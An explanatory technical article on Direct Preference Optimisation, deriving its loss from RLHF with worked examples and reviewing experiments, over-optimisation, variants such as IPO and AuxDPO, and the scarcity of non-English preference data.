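# Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) beyond English: batch size, negative examples and the limits of the method

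## Training a language model on human comparisons

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on large amounts of text, to give the kind of answer people prefer. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented the method as a shorter route to a result that had previously required a separate scoring model and a stage of reinforcement learning. DPO takes its objective and most of its vocabulary from that older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

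### Probabilities and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write in a form equivalent to

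π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

with x for the prompt, y for the answer and y₁, y₂ and so on for its tokens. The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that picks actions. Here the policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers.

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Logarithms turn the product into a sum: −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02, which is the log of 0.36. For an answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ and the log-probability about −44.6, so training code works with the logs. Every extra token lowers the sum unless its probability is 1, so a long answer has a lower log-probability than a short one even when its tokens are just as predictable.

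### Imitating answers and comparing them

After its initial training, a language model continues the text it is given, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, at this stage. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced the right name and then continued with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia.

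Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by imitation. People or a stronger model supply prompts with good answers, and training raises the log-probability of each answer token given the text before it. Prompt tokens do not count towards the loss, the number that training minimises.

The drawbacks of imitation are that someone has to produce the good answer and that nothing in the data shows the model an answer to avoid. A better imitation score also doesn't guarantee a better model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that after one pass through their examples, the model became worse at predicting example answers it had not seen, but further passes still improved its ratings from human labellers.

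Few people can write a good poem on demand, but most can say which of two they would rather read. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Lambert makes the same point about AI models that supervise data collection. Human preference data is still expensive, and Lambert puts a smaller contract for it at around $500,000.

The data consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, also called the negative example. "Chosen" means only that the answer was judged better than the rejected one, so both may be wrong or both may be excellent.

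### From comparisons to scores

To get from pairs to something a model can optimise, RLHF assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical score, its reward r, and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and people should choose A about 73% of the time. If the difference is 3, they should choose A about 95% of the time, and if the scores are equal, 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference.

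Assuming a single score per answer is a strong assumption. It rules out circular preferences and treats any disagreement between annotators as noise around a common scale. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, that rate would correspond to a difference of about 1.6 points between the two answers' scores.

A reward model is a language model that estimates these scores. Engineers usually take the fine-tuned model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the pairs with the loss

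−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, but the absolute scores can drift.

### RLHF in three steps

The standard version of RLHF comes from InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022. Current training methods use more stages and more data, but the three steps are still recognisable.

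About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on their answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because training one with GPT-3's full 175 billion could be unstable. The team also split the labellers into groups and tested reward models on labellers inside and outside their training groups. The models predicted the choices of labellers inside those groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

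The last step needed only prompts, about 31,000 of them. The policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning changed the policy's weights to raise the score. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and over answers the policy writes, is

r(x, y) − β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the SFT step. The term in square brackets, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the policy gives an answer a log-probability of −40 and the reference model gives it −44, the policy is about 55 times as likely to produce that answer, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.4. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

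The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to the sort of answers the fine-tuned model wrote. Its scores are unreliable for very different answers, and without the penalty, optimisation will lead to badly written text that scores well. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Because the policy samples discrete tokens, the score cannot be backpropagated through the sampling step. Early RLHF usually worked around this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses an additional network, the value model, to predict at each token how much reward to expect from there. PPO raises a token's probability if the outcome is better than predicted and lowers it if the outcome is worse. It also divides each token's new probability by its probability when the policy generated the answer, and clips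 this ratio. With a clipping limit of 0.2, raising a good token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value does not improve the objective further, which discourages large updates.

| Step | Models in memory | Sampling | Main things to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | None during training | Learning rate, number of passes |
| Reward model | Reward model | Answers to compare, written beforehand | Learning rate; usually a single pass, to avoid overfitting |
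| PPO with KL penalty | Policy, reference model, reward model, value model | New answers throughout training | β, clipping limit, learning rate, sampling settings |

At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes of memory. Four such models take up 64 gigabytes, and training needs additional memory for the two it updates, the policy and the value model. Some later algorithms do without the value model. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), for instance, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the reward of each answer is compared with the average reward of the others. RLOO still needs a reward model and new answers generated during training.

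Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe, including tuning, can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing power of the final runs. He also cites figures for Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open model from 2025. Its makers needed about 18 hours for a full sweep of DPO learning rates, with 64 graphics processors per run. The first reinforcement-learning runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. This is only a rough comparison of DPO with RLHF, because reinforcement learning on that model relied on answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

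Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a plain GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Updates, batches and who wrote the answers

In each training update, the program takes a batch of examples, works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss on each example, and applies the average of those changes, scaled by the learning rate. In preference training, the batch size is the number of pairs in each update. A larger batch gives a steadier average but fewer updates per pass through the data. With 50,000 pairs, one pass takes about 780 updates at a batch size of 64 and about 195 at a batch size of 256.

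Who wrote the answers also matters. On-policy data are answers from the model being trained, while off-policy data come from other models or from people. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means that the data come from the current version of the model. Lambert points out that researchers on preference training use the term more loosely, for answers the same model wrote before preference training began. PPO trains on text the model has just written, whereas a public dataset of pairs is usually off-policy for any model trained on it.

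A related distinction is between offline and online RLHF. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines offline RLHF as training on a fixed set of comparisons, and online RLHF as training that can collect more along the way. DPO in its original form is offline. A fixed dataset can still start out on-policy in the looser sense, if the model being fine-tuned wrote the responses, but it becomes less so as updates change the policy.

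### Win rates and automatic judges

Most results on preference training are reported as win rates. Two models answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer to each or declares a tie. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Aya 23 8B, an open model for 23 languages, won 62.1% of its comparisons with Google's Gemma 1.1 and lost 29.4%, which leaves 8.5% for ties. Because of ties, a model can win fewer than half of its comparisons and still win more often than it loses.

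That study used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge instead of a person. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score answers or choose between them. It is far cheaper than human annotators, and researchers now use such judges to label training pairs as well as to test the results. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM judges' verdicts correlated closely with human ones, in English and in multilingual tests. But LLM judges have known biases. The order of the two answers can sway the verdict, so careful studies randomise it. GPT-4 has shown a preference for text that resembles its own. LLM judges also favour long answers, and preference training tends to make answers longer, so a model can win more comparisons with longer answers that are no better. AlpacaEval, a common automatic test, therefore offers length-controlled win rates, which use a statistical correction to estimate the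 result at equal length.

Small differences in scores may be noise even after such corrections. Lambert reports that in the Olmo 3 project, repeated AlpacaEval runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so a one-point lead in a single run is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Outside English, the judge may also be unreliable in the language it is judging. Dang and colleagues checked their reward model against GPT-4 Turbo and found that the two agreed on 87.3% of rankings on average across 23 languages, and on 84.4% for Turkish. This is somewhat reassuring, but a mistake common to both models would not lower the figure.

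### Why the data are mostly English

More than 96% of the InstructGPT dataset was English, largely because its prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Human annotation must be paid for again in every language, and most efforts to replace annotators with models have also concentrated on English. In 2024 Dang and colleagues described high-quality preference data as virtually non-existent in many languages. The few earlier attempts at multilingual RLHF had used preference pairs translated from English, and the resulting models performed worse than multilingual models with no preference training. Either the method or the translated data could have been the cause. It was also unclear whether settings that researchers had found by trial and error in English would suit other languages, or whether training on several languages at once would improve results in each or cause the languages to interfere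 with one another.

RLHF's cost makes such questions expensive to investigate, especially for groups with small budgets. Much of that cost comes from first training a reward model on the comparisons, then using it to train the policy by repeatedly sampling answers and scoring them. The policy already assigns a probability to each answer in every pair, so it might be able to learn from the comparisons directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

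## How DPO turns comparisons into a loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy can learn directly from comparisons. For any reward, a formula gives the policy that maximises that reward under the KL penalty. Rearranging this formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy. The policy can then replace the reward model in the Bradley-Terry loss, and preference training becomes a classification problem of predicting which of two answers people chose.

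### The best policy for a given reward

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is to find the policy π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

over answers that π itself writes. Dividing this by −β turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which policy is best. The task is now to minimise the average of

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y) / β

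Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), both terms fit into a single logarithm:

log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β))]

The denominator is a reweighted version of the reference model, with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These reweighted values don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Their sum is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β), summed over all possible answers y

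and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In these terms, the quantity to minimise for each prompt is the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reward, β and the reference model, so changing the policy affects only the KL divergence. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

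A prompt with only three possible answers shows the formula at work.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With β = 1, the reweighted values are 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359 for A, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for B and 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074 for C. Their sum, Z, is 1.733, and dividing each value by Z gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares each answer's exponential factor, which moves the policy further towards A. With a very large β, the policy stays close to the reference probabilities, and as β approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1.

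At β = 1, the policy in the table scores 0.55, which is better than always giving A, even though A has the highest reward. Always giving A scores 0.31, which is its reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69 for its distance from the reference model. Leaving the reference model unchanged scores 0.30.

### From the policy back to the reward

The formula for π* was already known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward:

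r(x, y) = β × log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that have become more probable than under the reference model and negative for those that have become less probable. In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.45 for A, −0.55 for B and −1.55 for C. The log of Z is 0.55, and adding it to each gives back the original rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

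Z(x) is still in the equation, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β × log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. For A and B, the difference between the implicit rewards is 0.45 − (−0.55) = 1, exactly the difference between the original rewards. With y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

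P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(β × log [π*(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β × log [π*(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

The expression inside σ is the margin. The same cancellation occurs when annotators rank more than two answers, under the Plackett-Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley-Terry.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't restrict which preferences the model can learn. Two sets of rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, such as 1, 0, −1 and 0.45, −0.55, −1.55, predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. Each family of rewards related in this way contains exactly one member that is β times a log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. The proof assumes the policy can represent any distribution over answers, and a real network trained on a limited number of pairs can fall short of what the proof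 allows.

The cancelled term also partly explains why PPO can be unstable. In reinforcement learning, β × log Z(x) acts as a baseline for the prompt. Subtracting it leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the updates less noisy. A learned value model can approximate this baseline but can be difficult to train. Some earlier projects instead used the score of a single human-written answer. DPO needs no baseline because its loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

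### The loss on one pair

In training, the current policy π takes the place of the unknown π*. The loss on a pair is

−log σ(β × log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β × log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

or simply −log σ(margin). This is the reward-model loss from RLHF with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores. Computing it takes four numbers, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the policy and under the reference model. The policy doesn't have to write anything. The reference model's two numbers never change, so Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation, has an option to compute them before training begins.

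Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −50. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin between them are 0. The loss is therefore −log 0.5 = 0.693, as it is for every pair at the start of training.

After some updates, the policy gives the two answers log-probabilities of −58 and −53. The log-ratios are now +2 and −3, so the chosen answer is about 7 times as likely as before and the rejected answer about 20 times less likely. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. The margin is 0.5, and the loss has fallen to about 0.474. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that people prefer the chosen answer has risen from 50% to 62%.

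The policy still gives the rejected answer a higher log-probability (−53) than the chosen one (−58). This can happen even when the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, because the margin measures change relative to the reference model. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 would give the same margin as +2 and −3, even though the chosen answer would then have lost probability.

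β determines how far the policy has to move to reach a given margin. For a margin of 1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 if β is 0.1, but only by 2 if β is 0.5. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model, as it does in RLHF, but the mechanism is different. PPO applies the KL penalty to newly written answers throughout training. DPO has no separate penalty to compute. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, describes the final distance from the reference model as static, because it follows from the dataset and the chosen β. In reinforcement learning, engineers can adjust the penalty during a run.

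### Why pairs already ranked well count for less

The gradient of the loss shows what each pair contributes to an update:

gradient = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x)]

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the slope of a quantity with respect to each of the model's weights. Training moves the weights opposite to the gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor σ(−margin) scales this push for each pair. It equals 1 − σ(margin), the probability of the wrong ranking under the implicit rewards.

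| Margin | Loss | Weight σ(−margin) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In the worked example, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.378 as the margin grows from 0 to 0.5. At a margin of 5, the implicit rewards already give the label a probability above 99%, so widening the margin further would hardly improve the fit. A pair ranked against its label, with a margin of −2, has about seven times the weight of a pair ranked in line with its label at +2. This concentrates training on the pairs that still need correction. But if an annotator marked the worse answer as better and the model favours the answer that is actually better, the mislabelled pair also gets a large weight.

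The weight is also the only place where the reference model enters the gradient. Without it, each update would push the two answers apart with the same force however far they had already moved. Rafailov and colleagues tried an objective of this kind, called Unlikelihood, and found that it produced meaningless text on harder tasks. Two sample summaries of Reddit posts consist mostly of the word "when" repeated. The team attributed the failure to unconstrained minimisation of the rejected answer's likelihood. A log-probability has no lower limit, so such an objective can always be improved by lowering the rejected answer's probability further.

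### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with at most 6 billion parameters. Their default settings were a batch size of 64, β = 0.1 and a learning rate that rose to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 updates. For summarisation they used β = 0.5. They did little tuning of these values.

The sentiment task was to continue a film review in a positive tone, given its first two to eight tokens. An existing sentiment classifier replaced human annotators, so the researchers could measure the true reward exactly. A fine-tuned GPT-2 Large wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave 150,000 pairs.

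The team then made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods at various settings. Every 100 steps they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model, since a method can often gain reward by moving further from that model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores instead of those of a learned reward model. As DPO and PPO have the same objective, this suggests that DPO optimises it better.

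For summarisation, the researchers started from a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had already been fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The human preferences came from an earlier project and concerned summaries by a different, similarly trained model. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve the results.

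The researchers also compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a precise and concise summary, but only 47% when they asked just for the summary that best covered the important points. With the simpler instructions, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the team used the other version for its main results. Human raters agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as often. DPO's advantage over PPO is plausible, but GPT-4's 54% is less secure than it looks, because rewording the instructions changed the result by seven points.

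The same summarisation models also summarised news articles, which were not in their preference training data. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat those supplied with the articles in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's did so in 26%. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%.

The dialogue task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with 170,000 conversations that each end in a chosen and a rejected answer. No fine-tuned model was available as a reference, so the researchers made one by training Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the chosen answers. They did this so that it would give reasonable probabilities to text like the dataset's. GPT-4 then compared new answers with the chosen ones. Of the methods that needed little enough compute to be practical, only DPO improved on the chosen answers. It did about as well as or better than a method that generates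 128 answers to each prompt and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

The dialogue task had no satisfactory PPO result. The team tested a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the original Pythia-2.8B, so they treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. The case for DPO over PPO in 2023 therefore rested on the sentiment and summarisation tasks. The sentiment result was the clearest but also the furthest from ordinary use, because it relied on a classifier instead of people.

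### Generalisation and over-optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues asked whether DPO would generalise to unfamiliar data as well as a separate reward model does, and whether a DPO policy could label new answers for its own further training. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested both ideas in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using English data and models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often the implicit reward and a separately trained reward model picked the preferred answer in each pair. The two were about equally accurate on new pairs from the dataset used for training. On pairs from other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. Across five kinds of shift in the data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

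Self-labelling helped, but less than using a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues measured the length-controlled win rate of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Ordinary DPO raised the rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds on newly written answers raised it to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward and to 13.9% with labels from a separate reward model.

The other open problem was over-optimisation, in which answers get worse as further training moves the policy away from the reference model. It was known to happen in RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but the 2023 dialogue results declined slightly late in training, and the researchers wondered whether over-optimisation was the cause.

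Later experiments suggest that DPO can suffer from over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit task with seven values of β. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. When the settings allowed the policy to move far from the reference model, performance often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest.

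The same experiments found little or no correlation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the quality of the policy's answers. Standard software such as Hugging Face's trainer reports this accuracy during training, as the share of pairs with a positive margin, along with the average implicit rewards and the margin. Engineers can use these numbers to check whether the policy is fitting the pairs, but they have to generate and evaluate answers to find out whether the model is getting better.

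Training on newly written pairs doesn't remove the problem either. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier evidence that online methods also over-optimise, though they perform better for a given KL divergence.

### One stage among several

When DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models, and most open models described as aligned had only been through SFT. Lambert recalls that people took until about autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, two open models from that period, then prompted a lot of research on the method and its variants.

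DPO is now usually part of a longer recipe. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical components of post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts preference tuning between SFT and reinforcement learning, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows the same order. Some developers leave DPO out. *Rufus-Air* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning with a reward model, so that the policy is trained on its own answers rather than on a fixed dataset.

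DPO comes near the end of training for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of SFT, the second on long inputs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and then DPO. The 8-billion-parameter version also goes through a short final stage that trains it to follow a published charter of principles.

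The smaller model uses only online DPO. For each prompt, the current policy generates 12 answers, another language model scores them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair. With online DPO alone, the 70-billion-parameter version's answers became short and brittle, so the team first ran one pass of offline DPO over a fixed dataset and then continued with online DPO.

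For that offline pass they set β to 25, compared with 0.1 in 2023. Their version of the loss divides each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens, so for answers of 250 tokens, a β of 25 has the same effect as 0.1 in the original.

DPO raised the average score on the team's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the smaller model scored 80.2% after SFT. Its score was 80.0% after adding offline DPO alone, 86.1% after online DPO alone and 85.8% after reinforcement learning alone. Using online DPO after reinforcement learning raised the score further, to 89.6%.

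Online DPO keeps the loss from 2023 but brings back the sampling and scoring that the original method avoided. Training the smaller model this way took under 12 hours on 24 nodes of a supercomputer, eight of which only ran the judge.

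## When DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same result

The derivation of DPO implies that minimising a loss on preference pairs gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then maximising its scores under a KL penalty. For this to be true of a real training run, four things have to hold:

1. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
2. The policy can represent the best distribution over answers.
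3. The pairs cover the answers the policy may come to give.
4. Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

None of these premises holds exactly for a language model. But RLHF also relies on approximations, so a failed premise is a reason to prefer RLHF only if it harms DPO more.

### Preferences that look unanimous

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO and RLHF can give the same result even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. If preferences are circular, for instance, no set of scores describes them correctly, but both methods still produce the same best-fitting scores and therefore the same policy. This holds whenever finite best-fitting scores exist.

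No such set exists when everyone prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 100% only if the difference between the scores is infinite, and the best policy then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Small samples can cause the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time. Preference datasets often record only one choice per pair, and a single choice always looks unanimous. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so β no longer determines how far the policy ends up from the reference model.

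Near-certain preferences also distort what DPO and reinforcement learning optimise. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, both in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, log[p / (1 − p)]. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to about 99.33% therefore counts as much as raising it from 50% to 60%, since each adds 0.41 to the log-odds.

In principle, RLHF has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is less affected in practice because engineers regularise reward models, which therefore underfit the data. The reward scores stay finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

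Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning instead of its log-odds. Up to a constant factor, the loss on a pair is

(margin − ½)²

This loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5 and rises again at larger margins. With β = 0.1, the policy reaches a margin of 0.5 when the log-ratio of the chosen answer exceeds that of the rejected answer by 5. At that margin, DPO would still push the answers apart with a weight of 0.378.

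Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and everyone prefers A. The best policy under DPO always gives A, whatever the value of β. Under IPO, the probability of A is 99.3% with β = 0.1, 62.2% with β = 1 and 51.2% with β = 10, so a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In simulations with three answers and one comparison per pair, DPO moved all the probability to the winning answer at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. These were toy problems without prompts, so they show that the weakness exists but not how much it matters for a language model.

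IPO can also use fresh comparisons. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* reports that this online version is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method for finding a policy that no other policy beats on average.

Ties cause a different problem, because the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "equally good". If people split evenly between two answers, the right margin is 0. But an annotator who has to choose still produces a chosen and a rejected answer, and DPO widens the margin between them. Leaving ties out avoids this but discards the information that the answers are about equal. Another option is to include the pair in both orders with half the weight each, so that the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.

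### A policy with too little freedom

A language model has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible answers, so it can't represent every distribution over them. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed that in this situation DPO finds the closest reward that the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. Collecting different pairs can therefore change the result, even with unlimited data and no labelling mistakes.

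Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts with equal probabilities for all three and has a single parameter. Raising it makes A more likely and B less likely, by the same factor relative to C. Almost all the comparisons are between A and C, and people prefer A in 73% of them. To fit those comparisons, DPO has to make A more likely than C, which also makes B, the best answer, less likely. With β = 1, the probabilities are approximately as follows.

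| Answer | True reward | Reference model | After DPO | Best this policy can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| B | 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

In this example, DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training. RLHF would reach the result in the last column if its reward model had enough comparisons involving B to learn all three scores. A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, but in a real network the same weights also affect many answers. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant that adds extra variables to the loss to make up for rewards the policy can't express. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

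RLHF uses a policy and a reward model, and either may be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with RLHF when neither, either or both of these models are too limited, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
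| Policy is too limited | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, offline or online | Either can win |

If the reward model and the policy have exactly the same limitations, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the limiting factor. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a DPO policy has to turn that score into a probability for every token. The right probability for an early token depends on how good its possible continuations are, so the policy has a more complicated function to learn than a reward model of the same size.

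The same difference can make DPO need more data. Suppose an answer has 1,000 measurable features but only 50 of them affect people's preferences. In a two-token task that the researchers constructed, the error of the learned reward is proportional to 50 × log 1,000 ≈ 345 divided by the number of comparisons, while DPO's error is proportional to 1,000 divided by that number. These figures leave out constant factors, and the estimator with the better rate is impractical to compute. A practical version still benefits from having few relevant features, but its error falls more slowly as comparisons are added. The result matters most where comparisons are scarce, as they are in most languages other than English.

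The researchers also tested their theory on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weak, which the researchers attributed to an especially weak reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did as the data became scarcer. The direction of these results supports the theory, but the model is very small by current standards.

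### Answers missing from the pairs

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. Consider three answers with equal reference probabilities and a dataset that compares only A with B. If people prefer A 73% of the time and β is 1, the loss is at its minimum whenever A is 2.72 times as likely as B. This is true when the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.487, 0.179 and 0.333, and also when they are 0.073, 0.027 and 0.900, even if C is an insult or an answer in the wrong language.

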